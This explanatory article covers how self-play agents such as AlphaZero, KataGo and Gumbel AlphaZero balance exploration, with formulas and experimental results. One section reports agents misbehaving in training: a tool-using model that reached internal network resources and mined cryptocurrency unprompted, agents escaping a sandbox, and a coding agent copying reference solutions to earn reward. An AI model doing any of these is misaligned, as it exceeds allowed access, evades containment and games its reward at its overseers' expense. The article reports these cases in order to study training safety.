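# How much exploration self-play training should permit, and how exploration can be limited

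## What does exploration mean when an agent trains against itself?

In self-play, a computer program trains with copies or earlier versions of itself as its opponents, partners or task-setters. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical score (the reward) and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers have used self-play since the early checkers programs, and in the 1990s it brought TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, to world-class tournament level. It became widely known through Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. DeepMind followed it with AlphaGo Zero and then AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone.

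AlphaGo began by learning from human play. One of its networks was first trained to predict the moves in a database of 160,000 expert games, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020). AlphaGo Zero used no such database, so its own choices determined which positions it learned from, even at the start of training. A program that learns this way and always opens the same way collects no data about other openings.

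Exploration means choosing actions that do not look best now, in order to learn what they lead to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, defines it in nearly these terms and holds that every agent that learns on its own needs some of it. Exploitation, the opposite, means playing whatever currently looks strongest. An agent that explores more exploits less over the same number of games. A game that includes a doubtful move is probably a worse game, and its result is a poorer guide to how the earlier positions turn out under good play. But a program that never tries doubtful moves cannot find out which moves it has underrated.

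### One turn of the loop

AlphaZero is the standard example of the self-play loop, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it in full. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is a single number that estimates how the game will end. The reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

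Before each move, the agent runs a tree search that looks ahead through possible continuations, rather than playing directly from the network's output. Each pass of the search starts at the current position and follows one line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. A rule called PUCT chooses the moves in each pass by combining the value found so far with a bonus for moves that have a high network probability and few visits. The network then estimates the value of the new position, and the search uses the estimate to update the value of every move along the line. AlphaZero made 800 passes per move in training.

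Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a simple case of what this buys. The network may at first favour a move that wins a pawn. The search then turns up a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate of the pawn grab and spends more of its passes on a safer move. His own small chess network shows how much the search adds. Playing without it, the network reached a rating of about 1,660 Elo, and with 100,000 passes per move about 3,250. (On the Elo scale a lead of 400 points means odds of roughly ten to one.)

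When the search ends, the share of passes that each move received forms a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's own. The agent draws its move from these. The other side does the same with the same network, and so on until the game finishes. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with three parts: the position, the search probabilities π, and the final result z. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

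(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value for the position, p(a) is its probability for move a, and the sum runs over the moves. The first term pulls the value towards what happened in the game. The second pulls the policy towards what the search preferred, so that a move with a network probability of 10% that drew 60% of the passes will start higher next time. The last term, with a small constant c, keeps the parameters from growing too large.

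The adjusted network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network began generating games only after it had won more than 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest parameters. In chess it played 44 million games in nine hours on about 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. Braun's run took two and a half days to play 3.25 million games on one machine with eight graphics processors.

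Plaat attributes much of self-play's speed to the teacher and pupil being equally skilled. A beginner plays a beginner, whose mistakes are easy to learn from, and the problems get harder only as the player improves. This also means that no outsider checks which problems come up.

### Why an untried strategy stays uncorrected

Suppose the network overrates one move in a position and underrates another. The agent plays the overrated move, loses more often than the value estimate predicted, and training lowers the estimate. The search tries the underrated move rarely or never, so its training target is close to zero and the next network gives it an even smaller probability. Because no game reaches the positions that follow this move, no result can correct the estimate. Training therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates, which is the basic argument for exploration.

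Self-play makes the problem worse, because the opponent has the same network and the same misjudgement. If neither side ever plays a certain attack, the agent misses the chance to use it and gets no practice defending against it. A human or a different program might play it in the first game.

Neural networks lessen this somewhat, because training on one position also changes the output for similar positions. The estimate for a move can therefore change without the agent trying it, though the new estimate isn't guaranteed to be more accurate.

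Resignation is a small practical example. Braun's program resigns games that look clearly lost, which saves a lot of computation. But if it resigned every such game, it would never learn whether it could have saved any of them. So it has to play some of them to the end, just to measure how often resigning would have been a mistake.

### Two measures: entropy and KL divergence

It helps to measure how much a policy varies and how far it has moved. For example, an agent may face a situation with two possible actions, A and B.

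Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. The formula, in bits, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the actions. A policy that picks A and B with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. A policy of 90% A and 10% B has 0.47 bits, and one of 99% A and 1% B has 0.08. A policy that always picks A has zero entropy, and the agent collects no further data about B.

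KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For policies P and Q, it is Σ P log₂(P/Q). If Q is the even policy and P chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, the divergence of P from Q is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. The order matters, since the divergence of Q from P is 0.74 bits. If P sometimes takes an action to which Q gives zero probability, the divergence of P from Q is infinite.

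Two policies can have the same entropy even when the KL divergence between them is large. A policy that chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time has the same entropy as one that chooses A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, but the divergence between them is 2.5 bits. An agent could move from one to the other during training and end with the same entropy it started with. Entropy can therefore show whether an agent is still trying things, and KL divergence can show whether it still behaves like a known policy.

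In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained an agent to play Big 2, a four-player card game in which each player tries to be the first to get rid of all their cards. The agent had no search and learned only by adjusting its policy after each batch of games. Its entropy fell steadily through training, until it often put more than 90% probability on a single play even in situations that were far from clear, such as the opening. Patwa then added a reward for entropy. Without this reward, the agent won 37.1% of games against three copies of his strongest hand-written opponent, where an even share would be 25%. A weight of 0.05 on entropy raised this to 43.5%, and a weight of 0.10 gave 39.7%. Each figure comes from 1,000 games and one training run, so the results don't establish the exact best weight. But the 0.05 weight also did best against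 his two weaker opponents, which makes it more believable that some enforced variety helped and that doubling the weight helped less.

### Where exploration enters

Designers can add exploration to self-play at four points in the loop.

An agent can explore inside its search and in the moves it actually plays. AlphaZero mixes random probabilities into the network's own at the position where the search starts, so that the search occasionally tries moves to which the network gives a tiny probability. In training, AlphaZero then picks moves in proportion to the number of search passes they received, so it plays the second-best move fairly often. In test matches it always plays the move with the most passes. The search can also examine a move and reject it, so that the move is explored but never played. An agent without a search, like the one in Big 2, can explore only by varying the moves it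 plays.

Exploration can also be added at a third point, the starting position. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, called AlphaZero's exploration simplistic and pointed out that games that always begin at the opening often end before reaching the deeper parts of the game tree. Their program, Go-Exploit, starts some games from an archive of interesting positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes a related method that begins training near the end of the game and gradually moves the start back towards the opening. Braun starts about half his games from archived positions and the rest after a few random moves.

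The opponent also affects what the agent explores, because it makes half the moves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the rule for picking opponents as an explicit part of its general description of self-play. The simplest rule is to play the agent's current copy, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the agent can then cycle through the same strategies and forget how to beat its earlier versions. Mixing in all past versions breaks the cycle but wastes many games on weak players, so some designers pick past versions by how hard they are to beat.

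Patwa's card game suggests how much the training opponent can matter. An agent trained only against his strongest hand-written player won 37.8% of its test games against that same player, while an agent trained against its own current copy won 43.5%. He hypothesises that a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same few kinds of situation, so the learner sees too little of the rest. An agent trained against saved earlier versions of itself won 40.6%, but with one run per setting, a gap of three points could easily be chance.

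### Harm during training and harm learned from it

So far the discussion has been about whether an agent explores enough. People who want to limit exploration may be worried about either of two quite different harms: that the agent does damage while it is still learning, or that it learns something bad and keeps doing it.

Exploration does hardly any damage in a Go simulator. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go against itself, so it was the loser in practically all of them, but losing did no harm and even terrible moves produced training data. Amodei and colleagues contrast this with machines that act in the world. A robot helicopter that tries a new manoeuvre may hit the ground, and a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods ignore such dangers because they pick actions at random or treat untried actions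 as promising. Amodei and colleagues add that more purposeful exploration could be worse, because consistently following a bad plan may do more harm than acting at random.

Exploration is now risky for software agents with access to real tools, as it was for the helicopter. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training ROME, a language model that runs code and operates other programs. During reinforcement learning, the agent tried to reach internal network resources and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though no task had called for either. The developers found out from a firewall's security alerts, after their training curves had shown no sign of it. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had stopped training after its agents again got out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to seal them off. ROME was trained on tasks rather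 than against a copy of itself, but its exploration was risky because it had access to real systems, and a self-play agent with the same access would carry the same risk.

An agent can learn bad habits without any contact with the outside world. The best-known kind comes from reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a real case, in which a coding agent in training sometimes got hold of the reference source code instead of solving the programming problems it was given. The developers responded by hiding the project's version history and blocking most network access.

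Exploration can both cause and expose bad habits in self-play. An agent has to stumble on a trick before training can reinforce it, so less exploration means fewer chances of finding one. Once the agent finds a trick, training reinforces it, and Amodei and colleagues note that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward is not inclined to stop. But too little exploration also leads to bad habits, because when both copies of the agent overlook the same weakness, only an unusual move would expose it.

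The two worries also call for different limits. If a single act can do serious damage, making it rare is not enough, because an action with a probability of one in a million will come up about 44 times in 44 million games if each game offers one chance to take it. With a habit, what matters is how often it occurs and whether it is rewarded. One copied solution harms no one, and training will tend to make copying rarer if it earns nothing, but if copying earns full marks, each repetition makes the next more likely.

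## How does a search decide how often to try an unlikely move?

On an empty Go board a player has 362 options, including passing, so trying each one twice would use most of AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move before the search had followed any line in depth. The program therefore needs a rule for dividing its simulations between moves that look good and moves it has hardly examined, and the one it uses derives from work on how to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts.

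### Slot machines and UCB1

Suppose a gambler faces several slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout, and plays one at a time. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule called UCB1 for machines that pay between 0 and 1. The gambler plays every machine once and from then on always chooses the machine with the highest score, which for machine j is

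x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the machine's average payout so far, nⱼ is the number of times the gambler has played it, and n is the total number of plays on all machines. The square root is the exploration bonus. After 1,000 total plays, the bonus is 1.18 for a machine played 10 times and 0.37 for one played 100 times.

The bonus shrinks as a machine is played more, because an average over more plays is more reliable. Its size follows from a standard inequality, under which the machine's true average has at most a 1/n⁴ chance of exceeding the score, or one in a hundred million after 100 plays in all. This makes the score an upper confidence bound on the true average. A machine with a high score has either paid well or had few plays, and the gambler can find out which by playing it more. While a machine goes unplayed, its bonus slowly grows because n increases and nⱼ doesn't, so the gambler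 eventually returns to every machine.

The cost of this exploration is usually measured as regret, the payout lost compared with playing the best machine every time. If a machine's average payout is Δ below the best, Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 plays it on average at most 8 ln n / Δ² times, plus a constant of about 4.3. The gambler can pick the worse machine because of a freak run of results, which the confidence bound makes very rare, or because that machine's bonus is still larger than half of Δ. After 8 ln n / Δ² plays, the bonus has fallen to half of Δ, so the gambler picks that machine again only after a freak run.

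For two machines that pay out 90% and 60% of the time, the limit is about 1,030 plays of the worse machine in 100,000, and about 1,230 in a million. A gambler who picked at random one time in ten, and otherwise played the better machine, would play the worse one about 5,000 times in 100,000 and 50,000 times in a million. UCB1's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, and Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for a broad class of payouts, no rule can make regret grow more slowly in the long run.

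Auer and colleagues also tested related rules with adjustable exploration. Regret grew in proportion to the number of plays when the rules explored too little, but still grew logarithmically, though more steeply, when they explored too much. So for slot machines it is safer to err towards exploring, but this depends on the fact that no single play can lose more than one unit.

### From machines to trees

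In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári applied UCB1 to trees of moves and called the result UCT. UCT treats every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem. The legal moves are the machines, and a move's payouts are the results of the lines that pass through it.

Unlike a slot machine's payouts, a move's results can change over time. They may get worse after many passes, when the search finds a strong reply. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that, despite this drift, a suitably enlarged bonus makes the probability that the search ends by choosing the wrong move fall to zero as the number of passes grows. The search never stops exploring, and the number of times it tries each move grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the total number of tries.

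In tests on random game trees, the number of passes UCT needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of final positions, much as it does for alpha-beta, the classic search of chess programs. The test trees included some with two moves per position and a depth of 20, which have about a million final positions. A search that sampled all moves equally often levelled off at a substantial error rate.

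UCT has to try every move in a position once before it can compare them. This works with two moves per position but is impractical in Go, where trying each opening move once would use nearly half of the simulations AlphaZero runs per move, and the search would have to try every move again after each reply.

### A bonus multiplied by the prior

AlphaZero avoids this bill by letting its network say in advance which moves deserve attention. In each pass, at each position, its PUCT rule picks the move a with the highest

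Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found for the move so far, P(a) is its prior, n(a) is the number of passes it has received, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The bonus still falls as a move gets more passes and rises while the move waits. But it is now proportional to the prior, so a move with a prior of 0.1% gets one hundredth of the bonus of an equally untried move with a prior of 10%.

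The constant c sets how much weight the bonus has relative to the values. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) set c to 1.1 for KataGo, his open-source Go program. In MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero that also learns a model of the game's rules, c changes slowly with the number of passes. Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero search settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the noise described below.

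An example with two moves shows how much the prior matters. Call them the favourite, with a prior of 0.999, and the outsider, with a prior of 0.001. Let c be 1.25, let the favourite have a steady value of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and let an untried move count as 0. After N passes, all spent on the favourite, the scores are

favourite: 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.999 × √N / (1 + N)

outsider: 0 + 1.25 × 0.001 × √N

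After 800 passes, the favourite's score is 0.144 and the outsider's is 0.035. The outsider overtakes only after about 8,300 passes, roughly ten times as many as AlphaZero runs, so the search ends without trying it. The calculation would be the same even if the outsider were a forced win. UCT would have tried it on the second pass.

The waiting time is very sensitive to the prior. With a prior of 1%, the outsider gets its first pass after about 217 passes. The wait also depends on the value given to untried moves. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaZero's values as running from 0 to 1, with untried moves again counting as 0, which on that scale is a lost game. The favourite's value then becomes 0.55, and the wait in the example grows to about 196,000 passes. At the start of a search with noise, KataGo gives an untried move the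 value of the position as a whole. This alone would cut the wait to about 1,000 passes, still more than 800.

Like UCT, PUCT in principle keeps returning to every move, provided the move's prior is above zero. This guarantee is of little use under a fixed budget, because the search may end before it tries an unlikely move. Training on searches that skip the move will probably increase the number of simulations a later search needs before trying it.

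### Root noise

AlphaZero's remedy is to disturb the priors at the root, the position from which the search starts. KataGo uses the same method, and Wu gives the formula:

P(a) = 0.75 × (network's prior) + 0.25 × η(a)

The numbers η(a) are newly drawn random shares, one for each legal move, that add up to 1. If the unlikely move gets a share of 0.2, its prior rises from 0.001 to 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.051. The search then tries it after about 27 passes instead of 8,300.

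The random division comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A small α concentrates the noise on a few moves, and a large one spreads it almost evenly. Silver and colleagues set α in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves in a typical position, using 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. KataGo, which plays on boards of several sizes, computes α for each position as 0.03 × 361 divided by the number of legal moves, so that α times the number of moves is always about 10.8. Under this scaling, most of the noise falls on ten or so moves, whether the position has 36 legal moves or 361. If Go used the chess value of 0.3, the noise would spread over many more moves, and each would get too little to matter.

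In Go, a given move receives a share of the noise as large as 0.2 in about one search in a thousand. But a share of little more than 0.01 is enough to get the unlikely move tried within 800 passes, and a given move receives that much in about one search in twenty. Because the shares are drawn at random for each search, the noise helps most in positions that recur over many games, such as those in the opening, and may do nothing for a position that comes up once.

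It also applies only at the root. If an attack depends on an unlikely second move, the search uses the unmodified prior for that move until the game reaches the position where it can be played.

There is little evidence for the particular values of α. Silver and colleagues report no comparison with other values. Wu's formula gives the same value as AlphaZero's on the empty full-size board, and he scaled that value to other positions without a separate test.

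The noise can harm training, because the network is trained to match how the search divides its passes among the moves. Suppose the unlikely move leads to a forced loss, and a single pass reveals this and gives it a value of −1. In a search of 800 passes, the move gets one pass, or 0.125%, which is close to the network's original 0.1%. In a search of 32 passes it also gets one, but that is 3.1% of the total. The agent would play the losing move about once in 32 such searches, and training would push the network to make it about thirty times more likely. In a large search the values found outweigh the noise, but in a small one the result stays close to the noisy priors. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this can give even a network that already plays perfectly a worse policy to learn from.

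### Forced playouts and a pruned target

In informal tests, Wu noticed that noise often failed even when it favored a good move. The network can misjudge an unfamiliar position, so the first pass might return a low value, and the search would then drop the move. In the two-move example with noise, if the unlikely move first scores −0.3, the search doesn't try it again until about pass 230.

KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of passes, which Wu calls forced playouts, to every root move that has received at least one. The minimum is

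√(2 × P(a) × N)

with the noisy prior as P(a). The outsider now gets its second pass at once, its third after about 40 passes in all, and around nine by the end of a search of 800. In longer searches the forced share dwindles, because the minimum grows only with the square root of N. A move that has never had a pass gets no guarantee, so noise must still bring it in.

Most of these extra passes go to bad moves, and including them in the training data would train the network to predict bad moves. So KataGo removes passes before storing the result. From every move except the one with the most passes, it removes up to the forced number of passes, stopping before the move's PUCT score would reach that of the move with the most passes. It then deletes any move left with a single pass.

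Suppose the unlikely move has nine search passes and a value of −0.5. KataGo removes seven of them, because PUCT would have given the move only two, and this leaves it with about 0.25% of the training target. If its value is −1, the subtraction leaves one pass, which KataGo also removes. If deeper search has found that the move is good, its score stays high and it keeps its passes. The network therefore learns from what the exploration found, largely without learning to repeat it.

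Wu considers this separation more important than his formulas, because there is no reason to think that the best spread of passes for a search is also the best training target for a network. His informal tests support this view, since some other selection formulas made the program stronger in matches but disrupted training when the program used the spread of passes directly as its target.

KataGo also limits noise to its full searches, which it uses for only a quarter of its moves in self-play. A full search makes 600 passes early in the run and 1,000 later. The other moves come from quick searches of 100 to 200 passes. These small searches, which noise would distort most, run without it and supply no training positions.

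In Wu's comparison runs, each of his main techniques improved learning. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about one fiftieth of the computing. Forced playouts account for only part of that reduction, which comes from all the techniques together, including changes to the network. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling added forced playouts and pruning to a different program, Go-Exploit, and found that it learned more from the same amount of data, though they call the evidence "not definitive".

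### What the search is maximising

PUCT's designers arrived at their formula by hand. Grill, Altché, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a problem familiar from other kinds of reinforcement learning. The problem is to find the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the average value of the moves under y. The second is a penalty for moving away from the network's priors P, measured by KL divergence. With K legal moves, the penalty's weight λ is c√N / (K + N), which shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Each pass goes to the move whose extra visit would raise the whole expression fastest, so the division of passes gradually approaches the best y.

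On this view, AlphaZero's search balances the values it finds against the network's priors, and a larger search budget gives the values more weight. In the two-move example, the penalty's weight λ is 0.28 after 16 passes and 0.04 after 800. Root noise changes the policy from which the penalty is measured, so a small search, where the penalty has more weight, follows the noise closely. The penalty doesn't tie the agent to a fixed behaviour throughout training, because each new network supplies new priors.

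The analysis also explains why the outsider gets no passes. At 800 passes, the exact solution gives it a probability of about 0.03%, but the search can only assign whole passes, and one pass in 800 is already 0.125%. Grill and colleagues proposed computing the exact solution and using it in place of the division of passes. Every move with a prior above zero then keeps some probability, and a good value found late in the search changes the policy immediately rather than after more passes.

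Their version reliably outperformed the original, especially with few passes per move. The tests used Atari games and simulated control tasks rather than self-play. They show that the method works better in a small search, but provide little evidence about which strategies it would find against a learning opponent.

### Sampling candidates instead of adding noise

Danihelka and colleagues began with a stricter requirement, that a search should never produce a policy worse on average than the network's own. Searching only the most likely moves does not meet this requirement. For example, if three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1, choosing a move at random according to the priors earns 0.2 on average. A search with two passes examines only the two most likely moves, both worth 0, and so earns 0.

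Their method, Gumbel AlphaZero, has no Dirichlet noise. It proceeds as follows.

1. For each move it draws a random number g(a) from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the logarithm of the prior. The move with the highest sum is then a fair random draw from the network's policy, and the top 16 are a sample of 16 different moves.
2. It divides its passes among the sampled moves in rounds. With 200 passes, each of the 16 gets 3, and the better half goes on to get 6 more each. The best four then get 12 more, and the last two get 25.
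3. It ranks the moves in each round by g(a) + log P(a) + σ(Q(a)), where σ is an increasing function that gives the measured values more weight as passes accumulate. The move that comes out on top is the search's choice.
4. It builds the training target from the priors and the measured values rather than from the number of passes. An untried move counts as having the policy's average value, so going untried doesn't by itself count against it.

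The guarantee holds because the search uses the same random numbers twice. Without the values, the top-ranked move would be an ordinary sample from the network's policy. Adding the values can only replace that move with one that has a higher value. So, as long as the values are accurate, the search does at least as well on average as the network alone. The halving rounds also suit the root better than PUCT does, because only the move chosen at the end matters and trying a bad move during the search uses only computing time. Rules in the UCB family, such as PUCT, are designed to limit the total loss over all trials.

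Danihelka and colleagues trained both kinds of search on a 9×9 Go board. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer passes per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 passes, the Gumbel version matched or slightly exceeded MuZero on the full Go board and in chess. The 9×9 results come from only two runs per setting, but chance can't easily explain why one version learned and the other didn't.

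With Gumbel sampling, a move's chance of being examined depends on its prior. Suppose one move has a prior of 0.9 and a hundred others have 0.001 each. The likely move takes one of the 16 places and the others share the remaining 15, so each has a 15% chance of being examined, whereas plain PUCT might not try any of them for thousands of passes. But a further move with a prior of one in a million would get a place in only about one search in 6,000. Dirichlet noise gives every legal move the same chance of a large share of the noise, however small its prior. Gumbel sampling lacks that protection for moves the network rates as almost impossible. The tests on Go and chess measured playing strength, which might not reveal a rare blind spot.

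KataGo, as Wu described it in his revised paper of November 2020, combined PUCT, root noise, forced playouts and pruning. Danihelka and colleagues tested their Gumbel search in research agents rather than in a tournament engine, then released it as open-source code in 2022. The Gumbel search still learned better when it chose the first 30 moves of each training game at random, with each move's probability proportional to the number of passes it had received. Developers change these settings from version to version, so neither paper establishes what the strongest engines run in 2026.

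## How are training games kept varied, and what does variety cost?

Most programs choose some of their moves at random after a search, instead of always playing the move with the most passes. A number called the temperature sets how often they play a move other than the top one. Without this randomness, training games would differ only when root noise happened to change the outcome of a search, and many would repeat the same opening.

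### From passes to a played move

With temperature τ, the agent plays move a with probability

n(a)^(1/τ) / Σ n(b)^(1/τ)

where n(a) is the number of passes the move received and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose a search of 800 passes gave 500 to move A, 200 to B and 100 to C.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 13% | 3% |
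| 0.25 | 97% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the agent always plays A. A move that the search never tried has zero probability at every temperature, even a high one.

AlphaZero samples its moves at temperature 1 for the first few moves of a training game and then plays the top move. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling tuned the number of sampled moves for their own copy of AlphaZero and found that ten worked best in Connect Four and two in 9×9 Go. MuZero kept AlphaZero's scheme for board games. For Atari games, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it lowered the temperature during training, from 1 for the first 500,000 steps to 0.5 for the next 250,000 and 0.25 for the last 250,000.

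Sampling moves early in the game gives more variety per random move, because a different second move changes the whole game, while a different fiftieth move changes only the ending. Sampling throughout the game would also spoil more games. If one sampled move in twenty is a serious mistake, 40% of games with ten sampled moves will contain at least one such mistake, compared with 95% of games with sixty.

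The drawback of sampling moves only early in the game is that the later part gets less exploration. Trudeau and Bowling counted the distinct positions that AlphaZero reached at each depth in Connect Four, and the curve of these counts bent abruptly downwards at the tenth move, where sampling stopped.

### The price of a random move

Random moves weaken the games, which affects what the value network learns. Suppose White has a position that good play always wins, but random moves later in the game turn one win in five into a loss. The average result is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and training pulls the network's value towards 0.6 instead of 1. That value is correct for a player who makes such random moves, but too low for the program in a match, where it doesn't make them.

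The labels are also noisy, since a single unlucky random move can mislabel dozens of positions in the same game. Playing more games averages out this noise but takes more computing time.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured the trade-off in chess with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The program played 100 games against itself at each of two temperature settings, with 1,000 passes per move. At the low setting, only about five games had a winner, and some games were still identical well past the opening. At the high setting, about 58 had a winner, and no two games were the same by move 4. A value network learns little from games that nearly all end in draws, so Joshi aims for roughly as many decisive games as draws. Using temperature alone, he reaches that balance by making both sides play worse.

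### Starting from an archive

Go-Exploit, Trudeau and Bowling's program from 2023, varies its training games by starting them from positions drawn at random from an archive. The archive holds positions from earlier games in some versions and positions that came up only inside searches in others. The program samples the first few moves after each starting position, so it also explores the middle and end of the game.

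Starting games partway through also makes them shorter. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit finished at least 147 games per training step, while AlphaZero finished about 75, so Go-Exploit's network trained on about twice as many independent results. Its value estimates were more accurate even for positions from full-length games, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on. Their mean squared error was between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero.

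The four versions of Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training on 9×9 Go, and 64% to 67% by the end. These figures are fairly reliable because they come from 30 training runs per method. Three of the four versions also worked best with one sampled move instead of two, which suggests that the archive partly replaced random moves as a source of variety. But the same three worked best with a larger exploration bonus in the search, so they did not simply explore less.

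The shrinking lead reappeared in later work. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) confirmed that Go-Exploit learns faster at first and then loses its advantage. Its explanation is that a beginner has something to learn from almost any position, whereas a strong player has already mastered most of the archive. The method it proposes, RGSC, therefore favours positions that the agent misjudged. It scores a position at move t of a game that ended at move T with result z by

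R = (1 / (T − t)) Σ (V(i) − z)²

where V(i) is the search's value for the move chosen at move i, and the sum runs from t to the end of the game. If the program thought it was winning for thirty moves and then lost, the position at the start of that stretch gets a high score. RGSC keeps a small store of high-scoring positions, starts half its games from them, and updates a position's score after each replay.

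In 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, RGSC finished on average 77 Elo above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit. A second test started from a strong Go network that won 69.3% of its games against KataGo. After further training, it won 78.2% with RGSC, 70.2% with AlphaZero and 69.2% with Go-Exploit. Each experiment had only two runs, but RGSC came out ahead in all three games. RGSC can score a position too high, because a sampled blunder near the end of a game makes earlier, correct estimates look wrong. Replaying the position should gradually lower the false score, though this takes a few games.

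*Expediting Self-Play Learning in AlphaZero-Style Game-Playing Agents* (Björnsson, Jónsson and Jónsson, 2023) reports that starting self-play near the end of the game and working back towards the opening also gives better samples, especially early in training.

### Branching where the result could change

A program can also create new games by branching from a finished one. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, which Cheng, Tsai and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes one such method. After a game ends, the program returns to positions where the outcome was uncertain, plays a different move and continues from there.

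The program picks these positions by their label change rate, which is how likely the result is to change if the game is replayed from that point. It estimates the rate from the search's value and revises the estimate as results come in. For the new move, it takes one of the search's runners-up. Cheng and colleagues found that when a deeper search chose a different best move, that move was among the top three runners-up 79% of the time, so the runners-up are much better candidates than moves picked at random.

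The program then combines the results of the different continuations into one value label, which reduces the noise. If a player wins from a position 80% of the time, a single result of +1 or −1 has a standard deviation of 0.8, while the average of ten independent results has a standard deviation of 0.25. Branches that begin with different moves aren't repetitions of the same experiment, so the real reduction in noise is probably smaller.

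All branches of a game share the same opening moves, and more branches per game leave less computing time for fresh games. Ten branches per game gave the best balance. Compared with ordinary AlphaZero training, the method improved sample efficiency (how much the agent learns from a given amount of data) by 58.5% early in training on 9×9 Go and by 47.3% late in training on the full board.

### Difficult positions instead of random moves

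Joshi's search-contempt makes game outcomes more varied by having each side play moves that are hard for the other to answer. The search uses PUCT as usual on the searching player's turns. On the opponent's turns, it uses PUCT for only a few passes, for example five. It then fixes the share of those passes that each reply received, and samples the opponent's replies in those proportions for the rest of the search. The search therefore models an opponent who has searched very little, and it favors moves that such an opponent would answer badly.

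In one of Joshi's games, White could have kept the position balanced with a quiet rook move. Search-contempt chose a pawn advance instead, because the network rated the resulting position as even. A deeper search rates it at −0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1, almost lost for White. The move was bad, but it led to a position that the network had badly overestimated for White, and the game's result could help correct that estimate. Ordinary search would have avoided the position and left the estimate uncorrected.

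To compare the two methods, Joshi chose settings at which each produced 1.38 decisive games per draw in self-play. He then played search-contempt at the low temperature against ordinary search at the high one. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of about 70 Elo, though with only 100 games the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 120. The result supports his claim that stronger play can produce the same share of decisive games.

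Joshi also expects search-contempt to cut the number of training games from tens of millions to hundreds of thousands, but he didn't train a network with the method. Search-contempt doesn't make openings any less repetitive, so a program still needs some temperature there.

### A temperature that follows the position

A rule that stops sampling after a fixed number of moves treats all games alike, though some are decided by move 15 and others are still open at move 60. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) makes the temperature depend on the position. The paper uses self-play to improve a Leela Chess Zero network that plays without search. The network's value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the temperature τ is the entropy of these three numbers. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0, when one result has a probability of 1, to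 about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Because there is no search, there are no passes to count, so the agent raises the network's move probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1.

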